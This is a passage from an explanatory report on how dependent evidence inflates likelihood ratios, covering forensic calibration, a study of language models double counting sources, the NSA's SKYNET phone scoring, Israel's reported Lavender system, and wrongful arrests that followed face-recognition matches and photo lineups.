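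Overstated ratios for impostors raise the Cllr, but only slightly if such impostors are rare. Suppose the face and gait programs both accept the same 1 in 1,000 strangers and never miss the right man. The correct ratio for a double match is 1,000, but the product rule gives a million. This thousandfold error raises the Cllr only from 0.006 to 0.010, both of which look nearly perfect. In a search of a million candidates, the same error raises the stated chance that a matching candidate is the right man from 0.1% to 50%.

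Fitted weights have a similar weakness. Ordinary scores largely determine the fit because there are so many of them. If errors coincide mainly among high scores, the weights may therefore overstate the evidence against the top candidates.

Small samples make this worse. In *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting*, Brümmer and Swart (2014) calibrated a voice comparison program with recordings of just three speakers, which gave 9 genuine and 27 impostor scores. The usual method, which treats the fitted curves as exactly right, gave overconfident likelihood ratios. A Bayesian version that averaged over many possible curves gave more modest ratios when it had less data, and it led to fewer wrong decisions. With ten speakers, the difference between the methods shrank.

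Neither method could correct for a change in conditions between the calibration recordings and the case. Ghatpande and colleagues raise the same concern about their own system, which they fitted only on blogs. An investigator may need to compare an email with a social media post, and people write differently in each.

A change in conditions can alter how much the signals' errors overlap, as well as each signal's error rate. In the earlier example, a tenth of clips were bad and produced all the false matches, and 1 stranger in 100,000 matched on both face and gait. If the right man always matches, a fusion program that ignores clip quality will correctly learn a likelihood ratio of 100,000 for a double match, averaged over all clips. On a bad clip the ratio is only 10,000. The program is well calibrated on a test set with the same mix of clips, but it overstates the evidence from a double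 match tenfold on every bad clip, and an operator watching a distant road may see only bad clips.

An ordinary reliability diagram can hide such a problem because errors in one group cancel errors in another. Lane describes a variant, the grouping diagram, that splits each bin into two groups whose accuracy differs as much as possible. It requires the features of each case, such as the distance or the size of the face, and some systems provide only a score.

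### Telling a language model to count each source once

When reports are written in ordinary language, a designer may have no scores to fit and may ask a language model to weigh the evidence, but language models can double count too. Shao and colleagues used 2,976 cases to test an instruction to count each source only once. Each case had three reports from each of two sources, and the cases covered four levels of correlation. The models were given the reliability and correlation of the reports, so every case had an exact correct probability.

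The table shows how far a model's answer typically is from that probability, in percentage points, without and with the instruction. These distances are calculated from the average squared error.

| Model | Reports err independently | Reports from one source always agree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | less than 1 → 21 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 → 21 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 → 21 | 18 → 3 |
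| GPT-6 Luna | 28 → 25 | no clear change |

Without the instruction, Opus and Sol were already within a tenth of a percentage point of the right answer in nearly every case, so the instruction had almost nothing to correct. Haiku did double count, treating three reports from one source that always agreed as worth 2.9 reports instead of one. The instruction removed most of that error, but it also made Haiku discard good evidence when the reports were independent.

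Luna had the opposite problem, as its answers tended to stay at the prior probability regardless of the reports. The instruction improved its answers to independent reports even though it rarely followed it. Its answer matched the count-once rule in 165 of 744 such cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the prior. Checking whether a model follows the rule would therefore have given the wrong idea of which models benefit from it.

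A gentler note, explaining that copies add nothing but different reports from one source may add something, did almost no harm to any of the four models. But it also helped much less where double counting was worst. With fully dependent reports, it lowered Haiku's average squared error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict instruction.

Real users seldom know how correlated their sources are. In a follow-up, the researchers withheld the exact figures and described the dependence only in words. Opus then came within a tenth of a point of the exact probability in 319 of 998 cases, and Sol in 435. With full information, both had done so in all 998. The researchers also ran the follow-up at a different time, and used a different service for Opus, so the missing figures may not explain the whole difference.

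Shao and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require knowing the correlation or the exact probability. A user who has enough past cases with known outcomes can run the model on them with and without the instruction, and keep the instruction only if it clearly lowers the Brier score.

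## Choosing military targets from phone data and behaviour

Some armed forces use phone records to help decide whom to kill. Calibrating a system for this takes many past cases with known answers, but an intelligence agency that searches the records for militants may have only a few, and it often never learns whether the people it picked out were militants.

### Strikes on names and strikes on behaviour

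In a *signature strike*, the attackers target people for their pattern of behaviour without knowing who they are, whereas in a strike on a named person they believe they know the target's identity. Analysts of a signature strike have no stored face or voice to compare with the target's, so they judge whether he belongs to a group such as Al Qaeda by comparing his movements, meetings and calls with those of known members. The main risk of a false match then comes from people such as smugglers, aid workers or reporters, who may travel and make calls like militants for other reasons, rather than from brothers and look-alikes.

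Published accounts disagree about how long the United States continued signature strikes. *Deadly Algorithms*, an essay from the Obama years, calls the practice "recently terminated". The Jordan Times' *Killer algorithms*, an opinion piece from Donald Trump's first term, says signature strikes still made up the majority of US drone strikes.

Phone *metadata* is information about a call other than its content, such as the numbers, the time and the antennas the phones used. It can support a strike on a named person by locating his phone. It can also point to unidentified people whose phone use resembles a known militant's. The Intercept (2015) reports that the CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place partly by following a courier's calling patterns, and that drone targets are often identified in part through metadata. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA),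 which intercepts communications for the US government, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata".

### The certainty that US rules require

The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) governed strikes outside war zones under President Obama. Before attacking a named "high-value terrorist", officials needed "near certainty" that he was the lawful target and was present. For strikes on other terrorist targets, they needed near certainty that a lawful target was present. They could therefore meet the standard without knowing a man's name, although the rules required agencies to use all reasonably available resources to identify him.

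In both cases officials also needed near certainty that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. One mistake can make both this requirement and the requirement that a lawful target be present seem to be met. If analysts mistake a man driving alone for a militant, they will be nearly certain that a lawful target is present and that no non-combatant will die.

The rules did not define near certainty as a percentage and left the agencies to agree on how to assess it. The percentage chosen affects how strong the evidence must be. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, reaching 95% requires a likelihood ratio of 19,000, and reaching 99% requires 99,000.

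President Trump replaced these rules with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). The new rules still required near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed, but allowed variations. Under an annex, agencies' proposals did not have to distinguish named high-value targets from others. The public version redacts how certain officials must be that the intended target is present. According to Common Dreams (2021), the administration kept the near-certainty standard for women and children but required only "reasonable certainty" for civilian men, who are the civilians analysts are most likely to mistake for militants.

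President Biden's rules of October 2022 required the president's permission for strikes outside conventional war zones and near certainty that the strikes would harm no civilians (Kokotakis, 2023). Trump rescinded those rules on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 version, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026).

Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty quoted in Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt*, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The US Defense Department, in its manual at the time, rejected this as a legal obligation and asked commanders to decide in good faith on the information available. Neither the treaty nor the manual expresses doubt as a probability.

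### The SKYNET slides

The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of 20 secret slides that the whistleblower Edward Snowden leaked, is the most detailed public record of how an agency scored people by their phones. The analysts wanted to find couriers who carried messages for Al Qaeda's senior leaders. They started with seven known courier phone identities, each a phone number paired with a SIM card's identity. They then looked for similar behaviour among about 55 million identities seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

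Each phone's records yielded 80 features, including how many different antennas the phone used and how many calls it received a day. A companion presentation described by The Intercept adds overnight trips, airport visits, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and using a phone only to receive calls.

To test a method, the analysts hid one of the seven couriers, trained on the other six, and checked how highly the hidden one scored among 100,000 randomly chosen phones. They repeated this for each courier and assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a target. The first method averaged the known couriers' features and scored every other phone by how close it came to that average. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, it flagged 20% of the other phones, or 43% when it used only features labelled "outgoing". Choosing phones at random would have flagged 50%. Performance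 was "much worse" than in earlier experiments when the analysts compared the couriers with ordinary phones in Pakistan.

They then tried a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees that each sort phones by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than a certain number of antennas. Each tree learns its questions from a different random sample of the training data, and a phone's score is typically the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. The forest did far better. Using only the outgoing features, it flagged 0.18% of the other phones while missing half of the couriers. After the analysts added more training examples from the agency's reports, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

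### False alarms among 55 million phones

A false alarm rate of 0.18% over 55 million phones produces about 99,000 false alarms, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also calculated. A rate of 0.008% would still produce about 4,400. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.0018, or about 280, at the first rate and 6,250 at the second.

The chance that a flagged person is a courier then depends on how many couriers there are. The table shows three hypothetical cases with different numbers of couriers, and in each case the forest flags half of the couriers.

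| Couriers among 55 million phones | Chance that a flagged phone is a courier's, at 0.18% | At 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 900 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 90 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 |

The improved forest could be very useful for deciding which phones to look at next, because it cuts 55 million candidates to about 4,400 while keeping half of the couriers. But even if there were 1,000 couriers among the candidates, nine in ten flagged phones would belong to someone else.

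Both error rates are uncertain because they rest on few cases. The 0.008% false alarm rate represents eight phones in a sample of 100,000. The miss rate is even less certain, because half of seven couriers is only three or four people. Even if the seven were a random sample of all couriers, the true share missed at such a threshold could plausibly be anything from 18% to 82%. The false alarm rate may also be overstated, because it assumes that no random phone belonged to a target. If there were 1,000 couriers in the population, one of the eight false alarms might well have been a real courier.

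Analysts could also examine only the phones with the highest scores, as they did with the top 500. The chance that a phone in that group belongs to a courier may be much higher than in the table. But 500 phones out of 55 million is about 1 in 110,000, and a test on 100,000 phones is too small to measure a rate that low.

### How the evidence overlaps

The 80 features are not 80 independent pieces of evidence, because they all come from one phone's records and one fact about a person's life can raise several of them at once. A man whose work takes him from city to city, for example, will use many antennas, stay away overnight and perhaps pass through airports. The slides do not show how strongly the features were correlated among ordinary phones. The analysts did not apply the product rule. They used a random forest, which learns from combinations of features, so with enough couriers in the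 training data it could discount the overlap much as logistic regression does.

Six couriers are too few to show reliably which features couriers share. Suppose 80 unrelated features each split the population in half. Six phones picked at random have a 1 in 32 chance of all falling on the same side of any one split, so on average they will match on 2.5 of the 80 features by chance. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, call such patterns spurious correlations and give the example of a program that finds a link between terrorism and shoe size. They also warn that adding features requires many more examples, which counterterrorism rarely has.

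The trees in the forest share this weakness. Each is trained on a slightly different sample, but every sample of couriers comes from the same six, so many trees can pick up the same accidental pattern. A 95% vote for "courier" is therefore weaker evidence than the same vote from a panel of independent experts. The test couriers may also overlap with the training couriers, since the slides count phone identities rather than people. If two of the seven identities belonged to one man, or to two men who travelled together, holding one out would make an easy test because the model would have trained on the other.

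To get more examples, the analysts searched a collection of the agency's reports for the word "courier" and took the phone identities they found there. They kept only mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The new forest was therefore trained on the agency's earlier suspicions as if they were correct, and the analysts had already selected these examples partly for the kind of behaviour the forest was supposed to discover. If a high-scoring phone also appeared in a courier report, an analyst would not have two independent reasons to suspect its owner.

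Verhelst and colleagues describe the danger of enlarging a small training set with people from watch lists. US lists have contained many people wrongly labelled as threats, and a program trained on them will learn the same bias. After such an addition, SKYNET's false alarm rate fell sharply, but the average of 1 divided by each hidden courier's rank, where higher is better, also fell, from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

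The analysts judged the full search by counting how many of the top 500 phones the agency was already monitoring. There were 21, about 33 times the 0.64 expected by chance, and the analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". The scores clearly reflected something that interested the agency, but a monitored phone is not necessarily a courier's. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included supposed members of Al Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

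Some of the 21 may also have been training examples. The agency was probably monitoring many of the phones named in its courier reports, and the slides do not show whether the analysts removed those phones before counting. The forest trained only on known couriers put five monitored phones in the top 500. If the analysts left the seven original couriers in the search, they could account for all five.

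### A journalist with a courier's phone

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide about him labels him a member of both Al Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and notes his employer. He "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

Zaidan's reporting explains why his phone might look like a courier's. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and travelled to meet people in the Taliban and Al Qaeda. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice, and in 2004 someone left another tape at his office gate. The random forest may well have been right that his phone moved like a courier's, but by his account the error was treating that behaviour as a sign of membership.

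Documents from bin Laden's house support Zaidan's account to some extent. The Intercept found that Al Qaeda's members saw him as a journalist they felt comfortable dealing with. In 2010 bin Laden gave instructions for handling Zaidan's questions about a documentary, and warned that journalists might be under surveillance without knowing it. Peter Bergen, a CNN analyst who had also interviewed bin Laden, called Zaidan "a first class journalist" and pointed out that any reporter who spent time with Al Qaeda would look suspect by this standard.

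Zaidan was already listed in the US government's database of suspected terrorists when the analysts made the slide. If officials had listed him because he met with militants, the listing and his high score both resulted from the same reporting trips and did not confirm each other, though a reader could easily think they did. The slides do not give the reason for the listing, and the government declined to explain it.

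### Did the scores lead to strikes?

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, became the best-known critic of the slides. He mainly objected that seven positive examples were far too few to train and test a model. He called the work "bad science" and said the measured accuracy would be worthless if the analysts had tested the model on the records they trained it on. He later told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method, but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

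His condition about reused records is only partly met. The slides show that the analysts left each courier out of the training data before testing on him, but not whether the 100,000 ordinary phones used in training were also used in the test. If they were, the forest had already learned to label those phones harmless, and the false alarm rate in the wider population would be higher than reported.

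The main reply to the criticism is that the slides describe an experiment. The analysts called their results preliminary and wrote that much remained to be done. Popular Science noted that the agency might since have refined the method or dropped it. It added that the government had evidently not treated every positive result as a threat, since 99,000 false alarms is far more than the 3,994 people counted as killed by US drones in Pakistan since 2004. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise thought it more likely that human analysts used the algorithm's results as advice, though he added "at least I would hope so".

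Zaidan claimed in a lawsuit that SKYNET had put him on a list of people the United States intended to kill. A federal judge dismissed his claim in 2018 because he had shown no link between the SKYNET list and the kill list, and had not named anyone on the SKYNET list whom a US drone had attacked.

Just Security also considered it unlikely that analysts chose targets from SKYNET alone. It compared metadata analysis to an informant, who can also be wrong, and argued that the weight officials give to each source is what matters. The SKYNET figures allow a rough estimate of how strong the other evidence would have to be. If there are 1,000 couriers and near certainty means 95%, the required likelihood ratio is about a million. The improved forest supplies a factor of 6,250, so the remaining evidence must supply a factor of about 170, calculated given the high score. An informant's report might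 be that strong, but a second look at the same phone's travels would not be, because the score already reflects them.

Just Security was also concerned that officials recorded the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". Without knowing who those people were, nobody can compare the stated certainty with the outcomes or calibrate the system.

### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli army reportedly used a system called Lavender in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Most of the details come from *Lavender*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Abraham begins with a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, proposed a machine to remove the human bottleneck in finding and approving targets.

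*Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) summarises the officers' account, in which developers trained Lavender on the photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they shared with those members. At one point, its list of potential targets reportedly held as many as 37,000 people. The officers said they knew Lavender was only 90% accurate but spent just seconds on each target. In a passage reprinted by Longreads, one officer put the time at about 20 seconds, enough to check that the target was male.

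The army denies using AI to pick out militants or to predict who is one. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says it directs strikes only at military targets. Meyer, who reports this denial, could not verify the officers' accounts.

Human Rights Watch (2024) found some support for these claims in a talk that Unit 8200's head of data science gave in February 2023. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology, but it could not document when and where the army used such tools, or how far analysts combined them with other intelligence.

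The tool in the talk used *positive-unlabelled learning*. Its training data contain some people whom the army suspects of membership and many whom it has not labelled. The program learns what distinguishes the suspects and searches for the same characteristics in everyone else. SKYNET's analysts similarly started with known couriers and a mass of phones that they assumed were harmless. In both cases the program can only learn to find people who resemble those already under suspicion.

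IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes the investigation's statement that someone with "several different incriminating features" gets a high rating. The published accounts don't reveal how Lavender weighted the features or whether it allowed for overlap between them, so they cannot show that its ratings were inflated the way the product rule inflates a score. But there is reason to ask whether they were, because such features can share a cause. The Unit 8200 commander's book mentions repeated changes of phone and of address as possible signs of militancy, and Human Rights Watch points out that people in war zones often have to change phones. A family fleeing its home might change both phone and address for that one reason.

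The officers' account includes one clear case of a shared error. Lavender reportedly used phones to identify suspects, and another tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracked phones to alert operators when a marked person arrived at a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army used a tool with this function. If a suspect had given his phone to his son, his older brother or a stranger, the rating and the location alert would both point to the person who now had the phone. An officer quoted by Common Dreams said this "happened often" and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes.

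Checking that the target was male would rarely catch this error. Suppose 10 of every 100 people marked were marked by mistake, and half of those 10 were women. The check would remove the five women, but about 5% of the remaining people would still be wrongly marked. If the people marked by mistake were mostly men who had received a relative's phone, nearly all of them would pass the check.

### What the 10% was measured against

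The reported error of 10% is probably the share of marked people who were not militants, which would be about 3,700 of the 37,000. If it were the share of all Gaza's residents whom Lavender classified wrongly, it would amount to over 200,000 people, far more than were on the list. In a population of more than two million, 3,700 wrongly marked people would be a false alarm rate of under 0.2%, about the same as SKYNET's first forest. The share of marked people who were wrongly marked would still differ greatly between the two systems, because Gaza had tens of thousands of militants and Pakistan presumably had very few Al Qaeda couriers.

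IBTimes UK reports that "internal checks" found at least 10% of targets had no apparent association with Hamas. Checkers have to decide who really is a member, and the army's own files are the obvious source. If those files drew on the same phone records and social connections as Lavender, the checkers would tend to repeat Lavender's mistakes and count them as correct, so the true error rate would be above 10%. The rate could also be lower if the files were missing real members.

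The error rate also depends on who counts as a militant. According to Meyer, the training data included some civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same definition, marking a civil defence worker as a target would count as correct. The Longreads passage also describes people with only a loose connection to a militant group, and anyone calculating an error rate has to decide whether to count them as militants.

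The error rate also depends on the threshold, which officers reportedly set themselves. Lowering it to obtain more targets would normally increase the share of people wrongly identified, so a 10% error rate measured at one threshold would not hold at a lower one. An error rate for the whole list is a poor measure of how strong the evidence was against a particular person on it.

In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), David Kovar, a cyber security and AI specialist with US defence contracts, said that Israel had used AI to produce an enormous amount of targeting information without having humans confirm that the targets were legitimate. For another of the Israeli army's targeting tools, the NZ Herald describes a stricter process, in which an analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer adds those that pass to a bank of targets.

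### Boats and Iran, 2025–2026

Since September 2025 the US military has attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The White House's 2026 report describes these attacks as "precision strikes" against drug trafficking organisations that the government has designated as terrorist, and justifies them as self-defence. It does not identify the people aboard or explain how officials linked them to the organisations and how certain officials had to be. It calls the restored 2017 rules the policy framework for US direct action, but does not state whether officials applied the near-certainty test to the boats.

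That leaves open whether these were signature strikes. They were not if officials knew the names of those aboard. If officials relied on the boat's route, speed and cargo, they had the same evidence against everyone on it. A mistake about the boat would then be a mistake about every person aboard, and officials could not have used that evidence to tell a passenger from a smuggler.

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, most public discussion of AI has been about speed. Fortune (2026) describes "decision compression", or shortening the time between choosing a target and attacking it. Craig Jones, an academic at Newcastle University, pointed to the scale and speed of the campaign, which combined assassination-style strikes with attacks on Iran's ability to respond with missiles.

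Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven reportedly helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds on average, although planners can prepare targets in advance and work on many at once. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. An outdated record can mislead every analyst and program that uses it, but without those findings we cannot establish whether several sources repeated the same error about the school.

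## When the second check depends on the first

The shared errors described so far came from shared material, such as one blurred clip, one phone or one outdated record. Investigators can also create shared errors through the order in which they work. Suppose police have a security camera's picture of a thief, and face recognition software finds the person in a large database who looks most like him. Police then put this person's photograph in a *lineup*, which mixes one suspect with several *fillers*, people the police know to be innocent. A witness views the lineup and picks the suspect.

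If the software found the wrong man, he probably resembles the thief, and a witness who remembers the thief's face may pick him because of that resemblance. Her choice is then not an independent identification, even if she has never heard of the search.

### What a lineup is worth after a face search

Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues (2025), in *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, tested how well 1,584 students could pick a thief from a lineup. Each student watched six videos of staged thefts and after each one looked for the thief among 6, 9 or 12 photographs. They picked the thief 59.0% of the time on average when the lineup included the thief, and picked somebody 29.9% of the time when it didn't. The six-person lineups had about four plausible faces, so an innocent suspect who looked no more like the thief than the others did had a roughly 7 or 8% chance of being picked.

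For an illustration, suppose that a witness picks the culprit 59% of the time, an innocent man whom police found through a fingerprint 8% of the time, and an innocent man whom software chose for his looks 35% of the time. The last figure is a guess. The likelihood ratio of a pick is then

- after a fingerprint lead: 0.59 ÷ 0.08, or about 7.4
- after a face search: 0.59 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.7

Since the face match came first, the pick adds only a factor of 1.7. The table shows the effect of using 7.4 by mistake.

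| Chance that the search found the culprit | After a pick, with a ratio of 7.4 | After a pick, with a ratio of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 16% |
| 20% | 65% | 30% |
| 50% | 88% | 63% |
| 80% | 97% | 87% |

A witness who doesn't pick the suspect also provides less information when the suspect came from a face search. Witnesses fail to pick the culprit 41% of the time, compared with 92% for the innocent man from the fingerprint lead and 65% for the innocent lookalike from the face search. If the chance of guilt was 50% before the lineup, a failure to pick the suspect lowers it to 31% after a fingerprint lead but only to 39% after a face search.

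In the bell-curve model, even slight agreement between the software and the witness can produce a figure close to 35%. Suppose that among strangers the software's scores and the witness's impressions of resemblance have a correlation of only 0.2, and that she would pick the 8% of strangers who look most like the culprit to her. The best match among a million strangers typically scores about 4.9 standard deviations above average with the software, so on average the witness would rate this stranger's resemblance about one standard deviation above average. She would pick him about 33% of the time. With a database of 1,000 strangers, the figure would be 22%. A larger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but if it doesn't, it supplies a closer lookalike and makes the lineup a weaker check.

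The fillers make this worse. Police usually choose them to resemble the suspect, since they don't have the culprit to compare them with. In its complaint for Robert Dillon, the Florida man whom police arrested after a "93% match", the ACLU points out that a face search selects a suspect because he looks like the culprit, so fillers chosen to resemble him will usually look less like the culprit than he does. A lineup of six similar men can therefore look fair even when one of them is much closer than the rest to the face the witness remembers.

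After a fingerprint lead, by contrast, an innocent suspect is no more likely than a filler to share the culprit's blue eyes or heavy jaw. Some lineup research, such as *Lineup fairness* (Carlson, Jones and colleagues, 2019), takes this for granted. It assumes that police never arrest a suspect because he matches the perpetrator, but they do this after a face search.

### Experiments on lineups and lookalikes

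Fitzgerald and colleagues estimated that a suspect picked from a six-person lineup is guilty about 92% of the time, if half of all lineups contain the culprit. That estimate assumes that false picks are spread evenly over all six people. If every false pick fell on the suspect instead, the same data would give about 68%, a likelihood ratio of 2.1. A real lookalike would probably draw most of the false picks rather than all of them, but he might also be picked by witnesses who would otherwise have picked nobody. The 68% figure therefore gives some support to the low ratio in the example without relying on the guess of 35%.

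In a much larger experiment, the suspect stood out for another reason. Colloff, Wade and Strange, in *Unfair Lineups Don't Just Make Witnesses Choose More Often*, showed 8,925 people lineups in which the suspect had a distinctive feature. Some lineups used one of three police methods to keep the suspect from standing out, and the others did nothing to prevent it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Witnesses Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects with 'Unfair' Lineups* reports that witnesses were worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones when the suspect stood out. The effect could be smaller after a face search, because a general resemblance is subtler than a distinctive feature.

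Seeing a lookalike *before* the lineup can cause a different problem. In *Digital Detectives* (Elphick, Philpot and colleagues, 2021), 285 people watched a film of a man stealing a handbag. Some then browsed an imitation social media site that included the thief's profile, others browsed a version with a lookalike's profile instead, and the rest saw no site. A week later, everyone looked at a six-person lineup.

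When the thief was in the lineup, only 11% of those who had seen the lookalike picked the thief, compared with 45% of the other two groups. When the lookalike was in the lineup instead, seeing him beforehand made no significant difference. About 45% of those who had seen him online picked somebody, compared with 38% or 39% of the others. That group had only 42 members, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase of 20 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that seeing a lookalike can spoil a witness's memory of the real culprit, but not that it makes the witness more likely to pick the lookalike.

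Several witnesses can share the error too. In *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, a talk for lawyers, Fitzgerald (2026) cites the case of Thomas Haynesworth, whom a crime victim wrongly identified in the street. Four more victims then picked him from police lineups. If each pick had a ratio of 7.4, the four would multiply to about 3,000. If each had a ratio of 1.7, as for a lookalike, they would multiply to about 8. No computer was involved in Haynesworth's case. Fitzgerald argues that any lead based on appearance has this effect, whether it comes from a chance encounter, an artist's sketch or a face search.

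In the extreme case, the witness cannot tell the suspect from a lookalike, so the ratio is 1 and a lineup provides no evidence. Rouse's *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* describes the case of Richard Jones, whom a Kansas court convicted of robbery. Fellow prisoners kept telling Jones that he looked like another man, Richard Amos. When lawyers eventually showed the witness photographs of the two men side by side, the witness could not tell them apart.

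Rouse mainly objects that courts often never learn about the search. Police run the software, put the result in a lineup and disclose only that a witness picked the defendant, a practice he calls *witness-washing*. A judge or juror who knows only about the lineup will naturally give it the same weight as one that followed an ordinary lead, and has no reason to ask why police included the defendant.

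### Arrests after a false match

By July 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 wrongful arrests in the United States after false facial recognition matches. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the wrongly matched person from a photo lineup. These cases show that lineups can fail to catch the software's mistakes, but they don't show how often, because when a witness rejects a lookalike, police usually have no reason to arrest him and the case isn't counted.

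Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, after a face search pointed to her and a witness picked her photograph. She was eight months pregnant, and according to Rouse, the victim had indicated that the carjacker was not pregnant. This evidence was independent of the face search, which cannot take pregnancy into account, and it was close to conclusive. Woodruff spent eleven hours in jail, and the case against her lasted a month.

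In Dillon's case, the ACLU says the officer's warrant application relied on the face match and a photo lineup. The lineup witness had not seen the crime. If the witness compared the photographs with the security footage, the lineup repeated the software's comparison using the same picture. If the witness knew the suspect's face from another occasion, the identification was slightly stronger evidence, but police had still chosen Dillon because he resembled the suspect.

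Other evidence did not depend on Dillon's face, and it favoured him. The suspect was supposedly a regular customer of the restaurant, which was far from Dillon's home. A search of licence plate records found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the crime. The ACLU alleges that the officer left both facts out of the warrant application, along with differences between Dillon's distinctive physical features and the suspect's. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, police used the match to rebut Dillon's statement that he had been 300 miles away. They therefore dismissed evidence that could have tested the doubtful match. No court has yet ruled on whether the officer acted unlawfully.

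The sheriff's office that runs face searches for Jacksonville Beach's police has since had a false match of its own. It arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, for car theft and held him for nearly three months before prosecutors dropped all charges in May 2026. The ACLU says this case also involved a photo lineup.

Officers arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee resident, in July 2025 at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota, and she spent about six months in jail. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports her allegation that Fargo police treated a face match as sufficient grounds for arrest and had no corroborating evidence. If she is right, there was no second check at all.

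The same question has reached a federal judge in Kentucky. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank in the town of Florence, and a detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a picture from the bank's camera through face recognition software. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter article about the lawsuit, reports that the search returned two different people, so at least one match was wrong. They were Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a man with a Facebook profile. Kilmer settled on Osorio, allegedly without investigating further. The only apparent corroboration was Kilmer's own judgement, which was not independent of the software's if he based it on the same picture.

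Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), citing a Reuters report, states that Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found good reason to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio as the suspect.

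The ruling in *Osorio v. Kilmer* allows the case to continue and denies Kilmer immunity at this early stage. It does not establish wrongdoing, which he denies. A rule against *uncorroborated* matches also doesn't settle what counts as corroboration. If a lineup is enough, police could satisfy the rule with a check that raises the chance of guilt from 20% to only 30%.

Detroit and Indiana have closed that gap by forbidding arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo lineup. In draft guidance that Fitzgerald quotes, a US working group on facial identification likewise tells investigators not to rely solely on an eyewitness to corroborate a match.

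### Examiners who know the first result

In a lineup after a face search, the witness can repeat the search's error without knowing that the search took place. A second kind of dependence arises when the person making the later check knows what the earlier one found. People tend to look for evidence that fits what they already believe and to interpret unclear evidence as supporting those beliefs, a tendency psychologists call *confirmation bias*.

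In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a picture of a robber with three faces that software had supposedly found. None of the three was the robber. Each face came with a randomly assigned detail: that the man had committed similar crimes, that he had been in prison at the time of the robbery, or that he had served in the military. Of the participants who picked someone, 51% picked the man said to have committed similar crimes, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

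In another task, the faces had randomly assigned match scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most like the robber, giving it an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest. But the scores had no effect on whom they picked, with the three faces chosen 35%, 32% and 34% of the time. So a score can change how similar a face looks to people without changing their decision, at least among untrained volunteers. The two tasks also used men of different races, which may explain part of the difference in results.

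This can happen to professionals too. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2006 experiment in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged, after hearing either that the suspect had confessed or that he had an alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements.

Even occasional deference can remove most of the value of a second opinion. Suppose an examiner working alone would confirm 95% of correct matches and 1% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 95. If he knows that the first check found a match, and defers to it in 17% of the cases where he would otherwise have disagreed, he confirms about 96% of correct matches and 18% of false ones. The likelihood ratio then drops to about 5.

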